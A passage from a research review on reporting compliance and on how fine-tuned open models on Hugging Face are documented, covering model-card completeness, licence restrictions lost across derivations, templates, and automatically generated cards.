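| Results on ClinicalTrials.gov | Yes, since the 2017 rule | Yes | Rarely, though NIH can withhold grants | No fines found | 41% on time in 2019; about 70% submitted at any time by 2026 |
| Results on the old EU register, all sponsors | Yes, if the completion date is present | Yes, but not easily before 2018 | No | None reported | 49.5% in January 2018 |
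| Results on the old EU register, 20 British universities | Yes | Yes | No, but they risked a public hearing | No, only the threat of a hearing | Average rose from 29% to 91% |
| Registration data on the new EU register | Mostly | Yes | Yes, permission to run the trial | Regulators can refuse permission | More than 99% of expected data present |
| Results on the new EU register | Posting is; adequate content is not | Yes, by opening each file | No | None by August 2026 | 50% on time; 42% complete |

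The results best fit the idea that authors comply more when something they want depends on it. The two highest figures, 97% and more than 99%, both come from cases where compliance was a precondition. The British universities came close without a precondition, but people who could embarrass them publicly had sent them a specific demand with a deadline. The Japanese grant condition is a possible but weak counterexample.

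A clear duty and visible breaches were not enough to ensure compliance. The American law had both from 2018 onwards, and most sponsors still missed the deadline. Both may still be necessary. An editor can enforce registration quickly because looking up a number takes a minute, and the parliamentary committee could demand missing results only because somebody had counted them. When a rule depended on a document's content, as on the new EU register, sponsors could formally comply by submitting a file that contained no results.

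These cases provide almost no evidence about the effect of fines, because no regulator among them is known to have imposed them regularly. The low compliance rates come from settings where sponsors had little reason to expect a fine. A regulator that imposed one every month might get very different results.

Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of four features that tend to occur together. The successful preconditions applied to registration, which is quick and happens when researchers are keen to begin, while the weaker rules applied to results, which take longer to prepare and can be embarrassing. The outcomes also differ, from a registration number printed in a paper to a full set of results. Several of the studies come from overlapping groups of researchers, some of whom campaign for stricter enforcement. Their counts are easy to check against public registries, but their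 explanations are less certain.

An experiment would be more informative. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on the same day. If it had written to a random half first and the rest six months later, it would now know how much a reminder achieves. It could test formal notices and fines in the same way.

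## How well are fine-tuned open models documented?

Most fine-tuned open models have some kind of model card, but the makers of most do not identify the training data, and very few write anything about safety. Documentation also gets thinner as people build one model on another. A fine-tuned model's card is on average about half as long as its base model's, and restrictions on use soon go unmentioned.

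### The first large count

In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had model cards. (Their text gives 44.2%, which does not match their own counts.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained. They found a training section in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Among cards for the 100 most-downloaded models, 47% had an evaluation section and 39% had a limitations section. Training sections became more common over time, while evaluation and limitations sections became rarer.

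Even cards with the right section often lacked the facts a reader would look for there. When the researchers sorted the sentences by topic, they found test results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards (0.154 × 0.269). They found a description of the training data in 32.7% of training sections, or about 24% of all cards.

Both figures may be too low, because software can miss a section with an unusual name. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of 105 models, including 97 names for information on how to use a model.

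Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models on the same site. The median card had 238 words.

### Do fuller cards attract downloads?

If fuller model cards attracted more users, uploaders would have a reason to write them even without a rule. Liang and colleagues tested whether fuller cards increase downloads, using 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards for these models, averaging about 600 words. The team then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change.

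They uploaded the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%), almost the same as the 2.4% rise in their comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that American Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the batches only a week apart in November 2022. The holiday fell in the three weeks after both uploads, and it should have affected the comparison models too. The successful batch had 16 models, so a jump in one or two could account for much of the average. The experiment doesn't show whether uploaders gain anything from a better card.

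Each card took an average of 40 minutes to write, which gives an idea of the work involved, but the writer had not made the models. Someone who had just fine-tuned a model would already know which data they used.

### The most-downloaded models in 2026

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all of them had a card:

- Model card of any kind: 498 models (99.6%).
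- Explicit licence: 425 (85.0%).
- "Safety-specific fields": 376 (75.2%).
- Acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses: 106 (21.2%).

The last figure leaves out the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so a developer who reads only those would not know it exists.

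The 75.2% may be less encouraging than it looks, because it appears to come from a keyword search and many of the keywords are ordinary words. Chae and colleagues took the keywords from a list of AI risks published by NIST, the US standards agency. The word "capabilities" counts towards both information security and weapons of mass destruction, which were the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models. A card that advertises "strong coding capabilities" would count under both. "Availability" counts towards information security, and "synthetic", as in "synthetic training data", counts towards obscene and abusive content. "Bias" can mean unfair treatment of a group, but it is also the technical name for some of the numbers inside a neural network.

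The search can also miss relevant text, since neither "safety" nor "refusal" is on the list. But words like "capabilities" are so common in model cards that the count almost certainly overstates how many developers discuss safety. The word "random" caused the same problem in audits of animal studies.

Mamirov and colleagues graded each topic in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. About 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation and about 60% had something on bias and fairness, but much of it was superficial. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. The cards were chosen for variety, not at random, and were probably better than average, since Liang and colleagues had found evaluation sections in only 15.4% of cards in 2022.

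### What fine-tuners write down

None of these counts separates fine-tuned models from base models. The most useful figures on fine-tuned models come from *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). While choosing fine-tuned models for an experiment, Han and Takahashi recorded how well the candidates were documented.

They started with six base models and collected every version on Hugging Face tagged as a fine-tune or adapter of one of them. Next they kept only the model cards that contained words about fine-tuning or safety, such as "lora" (a common way to train an adapter) or "refusal". A language model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each remaining card: whether it explicitly documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures.

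| Base model | Versions found | Cards that passed the filter | With training method | With dataset | With safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 | 436 | 148 | 60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 388 | 279 | 112 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 230 | 202 | 47 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 549 | 159 | 143 | 55 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 2,085 | 815 | 324 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 105 | 57 | 12 |
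| Total | 6,173 | 3,734 | 3,250 | 1,234 | 483 |

Of the cards that passed the filter, 87% gave the training method, 33% the dataset and 13% some safety information. Only 282 cards, about 8%, got a yes on all four questions.

The filter makes it hard to estimate these shares for all fine-tuned models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the 148 cards that name a dataset are 28% of the cards that passed the filter but only 12% of all versions. The true share is probably in between, because some of the discarded cards may name a dataset, though they are likely to be emptier on the whole. For safety information, the share of all versions is probably closer to the truth, because a developer who writes about safety would almost have to use one of the filter's words, so few such cards can have been discarded. That share is about 5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

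The answers also come from a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may have counted a passing mention as documentation or missed a real description. The safety question was easy to satisfy because it covered "intent or measures", so a developer could presumably meet it by stating that they had removed the model's refusals. It did not cover whether anyone had compared the new model's safety behaviour with the base model's.

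The count also leaves out fine-tuned models without a base-model tag. The tag is one of the easiest fields to fill in, so makers who skipped it probably documented other things less well.

A study of a single task gives a similar impression. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 models for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), which developers usually make by fine-tuning an existing model. About 80% of the 500 lacked detailed information on the model, its training and its evaluation.

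Fine-tuners usually describe how they trained the model but not the data or the safety tests, much as papers on animal studies often don't report randomisation and blinding. This may be partly because training software can fill in the method automatically, while fine-tuners have to run safety tests before they can report them.

### Are popular models better documented?

If users favoured well-documented models, developers might improve their documentation somewhat even without a rule. Researchers disagree on whether popular models have better cards, largely because they have compared different groups of models and measured different things.

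Three studies found a link between a model's popularity and the quality of its documentation. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) covered the 15,000 most popular models in a 2023 snapshot. It used the language model GPT-4 to score each model card from 0 to 5, based on whether it had sections on description, limitations, instructions for use, training and evaluation. The 1,000 most popular models scored much higher than the 1,000 least popular in the sample.

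*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) looked at 123,013 models whose pages linked to a research paper. A language model sorted the contents of each model card into eight fields, and the card was scored by how many fields it covered and how confident the language model was about each. Models with more complete cards had more likes (a rank correlation of 0.41) and more downloads (0.29). But the fields for safety and ethics were generally nearly empty, so even popular models may be poorly documented on those points. Models that generate text made up most of the sample, and their cards were less complete than the rest.

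The newest data come from *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 66,909 models in February 2026 and compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median model card had 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group. Card lengths vary widely within each group, however, so a random card from the top group would be longer than one from the bottom group only about 65% of the time.

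Wu and colleagues also found more code examples and more links to papers in the popular group. However, the two groups barely differed in how often uploaders declared a training dataset or recorded test results in the card's header. A user who picks a popular model is therefore more likely to get instructions for running it, but hardly more likely to get the facts a documentation rule would probably require.

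Among the 500 models Chae and colleagues studied, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model's card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Qwen models contained few.

These results are compatible. Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with extremely popular ones, and a correlation that holds across a whole site can disappear among its most popular models. They also measured content by counting keywords, a noisy method that would weaken any correlation. Wu and colleagues had a broader sample, but they excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of the models still in their data. Their "unpopular" models were therefore better known than most, and the gap across the whole site may be larger.

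A correlation between popularity and card length does not show that users reward documentation. Large companies have staff to write cards, and their models would attract downloads anyway. Only the experiment with 42 new cards tested the effect of documentation directly, and its two batches gave conflicting results.

### How licences change between a model and its base

Laufer and colleagues used the base-model links on Hugging Face to build family trees of models. Nearly every model in a family had a card, though some cards were only a few characters long. On average, a base model's card was about twice as long as a modified version's. A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since it can refer to the base model's card. But about 30% of the modified versions had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

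Of 320,065 links between a model and its base, 15% involved a change of licence, and these changes went in a fairly consistent direction. The researchers calculated the order of licences that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. Company licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, were mostly near the start of the order. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use, were near the end, as were licences that require later versions to carry the same terms.

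Some of these changes probably break the original licence. Developers who changed the Gemma licence most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how people use the model. Yet Google's terms forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. A user who saw only the new licence would not know that those limits might still apply.

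Merged models can inherit conflicting licence terms from their parent models. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined merges with at least one restricted parent. Developers gave the merged model a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when another parent was unrestricted, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues could not rule out that the models' age explains it.

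### How quickly restrictions disappear

The main part of the same study is an audit of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. Xu and colleagues searched for licence terms that forbid harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. They found 1,916 original models with such terms and traced 133,812 models descended from them, up to ten derivation steps away. They tested the software that classified the licences on 200 licence texts labelled by a person and a language model. It flagged 91% of the texts labelled restrictive, and 96% of the texts it flagged had that label.

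The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 derivation steps. If *h* is the number of steps from the original model, then

share = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

About 59% of models one step away from a restricted original would still display a restriction. After three steps, about 20% would. These percentages come from a curve that fits the data closely (R² = 0.98), though the actual share at any step may differ somewhat.

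The 41% loss in one step is hard to compare with Laufer's finding that only 15% of licences change, because the two studies counted different things. Laufer and colleagues counted licences of every kind, many of them permissive from the start, and apparently only where both models had one. Xu and colleagues counted a missing licence as a loss. They also found that missing information was the most common problem among later generations, so most restrictions probably disappear because uploaders leave the licence out rather than replace it.

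### How often a reader can tell which terms apply

Xu and colleagues also asked how many descendants have enough public information to determine whether a restriction applies. A model can pass this test even if no restriction applies. It fails if its own licence information or an ancestor's is missing, or if it is a merge of models with conflicting terms and the record doesn't resolve the conflict.

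By this measure, a reader could determine the status of 38% of models after one derivation step. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. It does not follow the halving formula. The halving rate comes from counting every path between an original and a descendant, whereas this measure counts each model once, so subtracting one set of percentages from the other would be meaningless. A reader may also be unable to determine the status of a model that displays a restriction, because another of its ancestors has no licence information.

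A model without its own licence fails this strict test even if its card links to a base model with clear terms. The definitions also seem to treat some clearly stated licences as unknown. Software classified a licence as restrictive if it forbade harmful uses and as permissive if it was on a list of permissive licences. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires modified versions to keep the same terms, appears to fit neither description. A reader who follows links could therefore probably settle more than 38% of cases after one step.

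Xu and colleagues put the "governance horizon" at seven steps, where the share of models with a determinable status first falls to 20% or less. The horizon depends heavily on this cut-off. It would be six steps with a cut-off of 30% and one step with a cut-off of 40%.

Seven-step chains also matter little to most users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of model downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation. A rule that improved documentation at the first step would therefore help far more people than one designed for long chains.

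### Why Python packages lose less

To find out whether all open software has this problem, Xu and colleagues compared models with PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the programming language Python. Programmers list the other packages that their package needs in a machine-readable file. The researchers took packages under the GPL and closely related licences, then scored the licences of packages that depended on them, from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for the GPL.

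The average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two. It then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three steps, while the share of models with a visible restriction kept falling towards zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that restrictions disappear because each uploader has to restate them, not because of openness itself.

This explanation is plausible because a Python package normally refers to the package it depends on, which stays where it is with its own licence. A fine-tuned model is usually a new set of weights in a new place, and its uploader has to write a new card.

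But the comparison is weak evidence for it. Packages lost about as much as models in the first step, which affects most users. The comparison also sets average strictness for packages against the share of models with visible terms. And the levelling-off may have nothing to do with inheritance. If strict licences are common among Python packages, the average would settle at the packages' usual level no matter how little each one inherited from the one before.

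### Copying the base model's terms or requiring a declaration

Xu and colleagues used a simulation to compare ways a model hub could fill the gaps. In one version, the hub copies the strictest terms it can find among a model's ancestors. In another, every model must have declared terms. If the uploader gives none, the hub copies the ancestors' terms, and if the ancestors have none either, it labels the model as restricted.

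The researchers varied the share of gaps that the hub manages to fix, and recalculated how many steps it takes for the share of models with a determinable status to fall to 20%:

| Share of gaps fixed | Copying ancestors' terms | Requiring a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

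Copying achieves almost nothing until the hub fixes most of the gaps, partly because a single ancestor without terms leaves the status of its descendants uncertain. Some models also have no ancestor with stated terms, so there is nothing to copy. A required declaration fills those gaps too. The averages at 75% are very uncertain because results for both methods ranged from close to the current seven steps to more than 30, depending on which gaps the hub happened to fix.

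Part of the advantage of requiring declarations also comes from the simulation counting the default label "restricted" as a proper answer, even though no developer chose it. A hub could give every model a status this way and be wrong about many of them. Real uploaders might also pick the first licence on the menu to get past the form, much as some trial sponsors met their deadline by uploading files without results.

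Copying works only for facts that stay true after fine-tuning. A hub could safely fill in the base model's name, its licence terms and a link to its training data, but it could not copy safety test results, so somebody would have to run those tests again on the fine-tuned model.

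## What do templates and automatic tools do to documentation?

Templates make documents more complete when they contain specific questions and authors use them while still writing. They also make documents easier to compare, because readers know where to look for each fact. But an author can leave the answers empty and still have a document that looks finished. Software that writes model cards has the same drawback. It can copy facts from a model's files, but it can also fill the remaining headings with plausible text that nobody has checked.

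### Prompting authors as they write

The strongest evidence for prompts comes from a trial of COBWEB, an online writing tool that follows CONSORT. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, recruited 41 master's and doctoral students and gave each the protocol of a different real trial. The students had four hours to write the methods section in six parts. For three parts, chosen at random by a computer, they saw the CONSORT item, a list of the details to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, they saw only an empty text box.

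The prompts depended on the type of treatment. For a surgical trial, they covered anaesthesia and care before and after the operation, which an author might not think of as part of "the intervention".

Before the trial, the researchers listed the key facts in each protocol and weighted each one. Two assessors then looked for those facts without knowing which parts the students had written with prompts. On a scale from 0 to 10, the parts with prompts scored 7.1 on average and the parts without prompts scored 5.0, a difference of 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7).

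| Part of the methods section | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trial design | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Randomisation | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Participants | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Treatments | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Blinding | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Outcomes | 6.4 | 6.1 |

The prompts helped most where students left out the most without them, and made no clear difference for blinding or outcomes. The gain was also smaller (1.4 points) for the facts the researchers had marked in advance as essential, because students included more of those unprompted.

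The trial's conditions favoured the tool. The students worked under supervision and had nothing else to do. The prompts and the scoring list both came from CONSORT, so a student who followed the prompts would score well. The control condition had no checklist, so the trial cannot show that detailed prompts work better than an ordinary checklist. Nobody measured whether the fuller sections were harder to read.

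Barnes and colleagues also scored the published papers on the same trials, all from two leading medical journals. The students did about as well as the published authors without prompts (5.0 against 5.5) and better with them (7.1 against 5.4), although only seven students had written about a trial before. But the assessors knew which texts were published, and students got full marks for stating that the protocol lacked a fact, which published authors rarely do. That scoring rule would suit model cards, because it is useful for readers to know that nobody recorded a fact.

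### A tailored checklist at revision

A second CONSORT tool, WebCONSORT, had much less effect. It combined the main checklist with whichever CONSORT extensions the author selected. Besides CONSORT-AI, there are extensions for several other kinds of trial, such as those that randomise whole clinics instead of individual patients. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) tested the tool at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Editors included a link to the tool in the letter asking authors to revise their paper. The website then randomly gave authors either the tailored checklist and a flow diagram tool, or the flow diagram tool alone.

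The revised papers reported 51% of the most important items with the checklist and 47% without it, a difference of 4 percentage points (−2 to 10). The researchers had hoped for a difference of 15 points. The top of the interval, 10 percentage points, is equivalent to one point on a ten-point scale. That is less than the bottom of COBWEB's interval, though the two trials scored different things.

People also had trouble using the tool correctly. Hopewell and colleagues had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because they did not report a randomised trial, despite clear instructions to the journals. The exclusions left the trial well short of its planned size, so it may have missed a small benefit. Among the remaining manuscripts, more than a fifth of authors chose an extension that did not apply or missed one that did. Tailored questions only work if authors know what kind of study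 they have. Uploaders on Hugging Face make a similar choice when they label how a model relates to its base.

The two tools differed in when they were used and how much guidance they gave. COBWEB's users saw the questions before they started writing, with each item broken down into details and illustrated by an example. WebCONSORT's users had already finished a paper, and they received a long list without instructions for each item. Hopewell and colleagues suggest that both differences mattered. But students in a supervised session are also more likely to follow instructions than researchers revising their own papers, and the trials cannot separate these explanations.

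In the BMJ Open trial, David Blanco's requests also reached authors at revision, yet most acted on them. This suggests that late prompts may work if they are specific and backed by someone with authority.

Early prompts also help people who fine-tune models. A developer who sees the questions before training can save a copy of the data and run the safety test on both the base model and the new one. If developers first see the questions on the upload page, they may no longer know exactly which version of the data they used.

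### What fixed headings add

Many medical journals require structured abstracts, which summarise a study under fixed headings such as "Methods" and "Results". The headings help readers find facts, but an author can still write something vague under each one. Barnes and colleagues cite a study of leading medical journals in which abstracts became more complete as soon as editors actively enforced CONSORT's checklist for abstracts. Such journals had already used structured abstracts for years, so the headings alone were evidently not enough to make abstracts complete.

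Pathologists who examine tumours went further and replaced the paragraphs in their reports with fixed fields. The fields cover facts that determine the patient's treatment, such as tumour size and whether the tumour reaches the edge of the tissue the surgeon removed. Before-and-after comparisons have generally found fewer omissions once hospitals adopt these reports, though hospitals often make other changes at the same time. Surgeons can also find each fact in the same place in every report. Templates suit this work unusually well because the pathologist has the specimen at hand and a colleague is waiting for the answer.

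Model cards are much harder to compare because they use hundreds of different section names. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested whether a language model could move the contents of cards into a single template that follows the original 2018 proposal. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 48 cards for popular base models, each with at least 1,000 words of description. The median rearranged card kept 94% of the original's facts, though the worst kept only 48%. Text ended up under the wrong heading in about 2% of sections.

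With every card in the same order, gaps become easy to count:

- 44 of the 48 cards had no test results for combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women.
- 19 named no unsuitable uses.
- 14 gave no licence in the text.
- 13 had nothing on ethical considerations.

These cards were among the longest on the site, but their length gave no hint of the gaps in them. Almost none of the developers reported results for combinations of groups, although such results were a large part of the reason for inventing model cards.

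In the same exercise, the software filled in the "Ethical Considerations" section of ten cards by copying the template's own explanation of what belongs there, so the section looked complete but gave no information about the model. In most of the cards where it got the intended users wrong, it had added likely groups, such as researchers and businesses, that the developer had never mentioned. Across all the cards, Toma and colleagues found invented or misread content in 10% of sections.

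### Hugging Face's template and automatic cards

Hugging Face offers uploaders a model card template with headings for the model's details, uses, risks and limitations, training, evaluation and environmental impact. Sections that haven't been filled in contain the placeholder "More Information Needed". A reader can easily spot this, but an auditor who uses software to count headings or words may miss it, because a card full of placeholders still has all the right sections and can run to several pages.

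Many developers never open the template, because their training software writes a card for them. Hugging Face's own training program can write one at the end of a fine-tuning run. It fills in the base model's name, the training settings, the software versions and a table of scores recorded during training. It leaves placeholder text under the headings for the model's description, intended uses and data, along with a comment advising the developer to complete the card. If the program cannot identify the training data, it writes that the model was fine-tuned on "an unknown dataset", even though the developer knew which data they used.

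Han and Takahashi found that most of the cards they examined gave the training method, but far fewer gave the dataset or any safety information. This fits the division between what the program records and what only the developer knows. Laufer and colleagues also found that templates and automatic text are more common in the cards of fine-tuned models than in those of base models. That is unfortunate, since a fine-tuned model's card is the only likely place to learn what its maker changed.

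Developers can publish the automatic card unchanged because Hugging Face does not check a card's content or structure at publication, according to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022). The researchers read a sample of cards by hand, including 50 from Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, and found that most developers had not provided meaningful and comprehensive documentation. Developers gave especially little information about how they had collected the data, what their test statistics meant and what they had measured on ethical questions.

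Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, a tool for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes side by side. DocML reminds them to write the card, particularly the sections on ethics, while they develop the model. It also helps them inspect the card and keep it up to date. In a lab study with 16 participants, those with the tool adopted better ways to check and manage their documentation, and thought more deliberately about the model's context and ethical concerns.

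This result agrees with COBWEB's and comes from a setting much closer to fine-tuning. But 16 people is a small sample, and participants in a lab have more reason to answer a prompt than a developer who wants to upload a model quickly. A field trial would be easy to design, because a model hub or the makers of a training program could show the questions to a random half of developers and compare the two groups' model cards.

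### Complete files with almost nothing in them

AI bills of materials are the clearest case of documentation that follows a format but contains little information. They are machine-readable inventories that list a model's name, licence, datasets and other components. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, started with 2.9 million models and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. They generated an inventory for each with a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool collects whatever it can find in the model's repository and scores the result out of 100.

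The score adds up five categories of fields and then applies a penalty:

score = *P* × sum of (*weight* × *fields present* ÷ *fields in the category*)

*P* is 1 if few fields are missing. It falls by 5% if the inventory lacks five or more "important" fields, by 10% if it lacks two or three "critical" fields, and by 20% if it lacks four or more.

The table shows the average share of fields present in each category, then the lowest share in the study and the points it earns.

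| Category | Weight | Average share | Lowest share | Points at the lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic information on the model | 20 | 81.8% | 71.5% | 14.3 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.5% | 6% | 1.8 |
| External links | 10 | 68.0% | 50% | 5.0 |

A model with the lowest share in every category would have 49.1 points. A 5% penalty reduces this to 46.6 (49.1 × 0.95), the lowest score Erfan and colleagues observed. So a model with almost no documentation still gets nearly half the points. The average score was not much higher, at 54.3, and raising the model-card share from 6% to the average of 19.5% adds only about four points.

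The required fields explain much of this. The tool itself fills in all four: the name of the file format, the version of the format's standard, the inventory's serial number and the inventory's version number. Their perfect score is therefore evidence that the tool works, but it doesn't measure what the uploader documented.

Nearly every inventory also had a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text. If a rule had required a description and the hub had checked only that the field wasn't empty, more than 97,000 files with placeholder descriptions would have passed.

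The tool, rather than the uploaders, probably caused some of these gaps. Intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics were missing from every inventory, although many model cards have sections on them, so the tool almost certainly missed text that was there. It may have missed real descriptions as well. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction methods may influence which fields appear. Their figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much uploaders write, but they show that a count of filled fields can be badly misleading.

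Even the 19.5% includes entries that took no human effort. The two most common model-card fields were tokenizer type (62%) and vocabulary size (59%). A tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens, and software can read both fields from a model's configuration files. Datasets appeared in 39% of inventories, technical limitations in 17% and an assessment of safety risks in 10%.

Among models with both a named dataset and a link to a research paper, 84% of those without a licence had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 37% of those with a licence. Some training program may be writing cards with a dataset, a citation and a limitations heading, but leaving the licence to the developer. This is more plausible than developers who forget the licence being more careful about limitations.

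The highest score was 68.7, which 269 models reached. Many were compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. A copy can reach the top score if its repository has enough files and links, even if nobody tested how compression affected it.

### How language models write cards

A language model can write cards when developers will not. Toma and colleagues tried this with the same 48 models by removing the existing cards and giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining readable files from each repository, along with the research paper for the 26 models that had one. They instructed it to fill in a fixed template, cite a file for every statement, and write "Insufficient information" wherever the files did not contain the answer.

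Two language models then compared each section with the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 averaged 1.4 wrong sections out of 34, so about 2% of all sections were wrong.

The true error rate may be higher. One of the two main judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was judging its own output. A section counted as wrong only if two judges agreed, and Toma and colleagues did not themselves verify the verdicts. Sections with "Insufficient information" also presumably counted as correct.

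Most of the errors (60%) were statements that did not match the file they cited, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, such as inferring a model's language specialisation from its name. The rest involved citations the judges could not confirm, sometimes because the sources disagreed. In a related case, the paper on OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper describes an 80-channel input, while the configuration file of the version on Hugging Face lists 128 channels. A careful human author who relied on the paper could make the same mistake.

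### Facts that nobody recorded

The generated cards had more gaps than errors. Seventeen of them lacked information on the training datasets, compared with only 3 of the 48 original cards. So for at least 14 models, a person had written something about the data that the software could not find in any other file.

The research papers supplied much of what the software did find. When Toma and colleagues repeated the exercise without the papers for the 26 models that had them, the section on training datasets was empty in 17 of the 26 cards and the section on test datasets was empty in 23.

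This matters for fine-tuned models, most of which have no paper of their own. Only 13.5% of Erfan and colleagues' inventories linked to any paper, and some of those links may lead to the base model's paper. Toma and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their test, so nobody knows how accurate their method would be on them. The main difficulty would probably be missing information. A typical repository for a fine-tuned model has the weights, a few configuration files that look much like the base model's, and perhaps an automatic card. If the developer trained on 5,000 customer-service conversations and never tested the model's refusals, those files might mention neither fact.

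More capable language models are already available and will probably make fewer of the errors described above, but they would still have only the same files to read. A hub could have a model run new safety tests on the weights, but producing new evidence is a different and more expensive job than writing a card.

### When software borrows the answer

Some tools fill gaps in a model's card using other models' cards. AdaQE-CG, the method by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, works in two stages. The software first searches the model's paper and web page for each field, rewriting its search query when an answer seems incomplete. If a field is still empty, it finds the ten models with the most similar tags in a collection of well-documented models and writes an entry from theirs. It may borrow entries on intended use, limitations and ethical considerations, but not facts such as the developer's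 name and contact details.

Fine-tuned models can differ most in those fields. Two developers might start from the same base model and use the same training method, so their models have nearly identical tags. But if one trains on medical questions and the other on role-play, the models will have different limitations. An entry borrowed from one model could be fluent and seem reasonable but be wrong for the other.

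Readers may not notice the difference, and automated ratings may favor the generated version. Zhang and colleagues had two groups of students rate 50 model cards for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. Both groups rated the cards that people had prepared from the sources highest (3.98 and 3.50 out of 5), ahead of the AdaQE-CG cards (3.74 and 3.32). But one of the two language models that judged a larger set ranked the human cards last of four methods. The gaps are small and the ratings covered whole cards, so this is not a direct test of borrowed text. The results are still a reason to be cautious about using one language model to approve what another has written.

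*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same research group, compares the quality of cards written by different language models with how much of each card the models fill in. Ten models wrote cards from research papers alone, and the researchers compared these with reference cards that also drew on code and web pages.

| Language model | Share of reference fields filled | Quality, out of 5 |
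|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 79% | 4.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73% | 3.94 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 22% | 4.28 |

Gemma filled more than three times as many fields as GPT-5-Mini, but three AI judges rated its cards lower, so a hub that chose between the two by counting completed fields would have picked the model with the lower-rated cards. Even the best model left out a fifth of the fields, and adding the code and web pages to its input barely helped, which suggests that it missed some facts it had been given. All the models did worst on subjects such as ethical considerations, where papers contain little information. Language models also generated the reference cards, and people checked samples of them, so the scores are approximate. The researchers advise treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review.

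### Coverage against filler

Automatic cards could still help a lot. About a third of models on Hugging Face have no card, and for those even a basic one with the architecture, licence, base model and instructions for use would be an improvement. Software can reliably copy these facts when they are in the files, and a citation lets readers check them.

Filling in the remaining fields with generic text does harm. Readers who see "More Information Needed" under "Limitations" know to ask the developer or run a test. If a smooth paragraph about possible bias in language models replaces that warning, they may think somebody has looked into the matter. The paragraph also makes the card longer and raises any count of completed fields.

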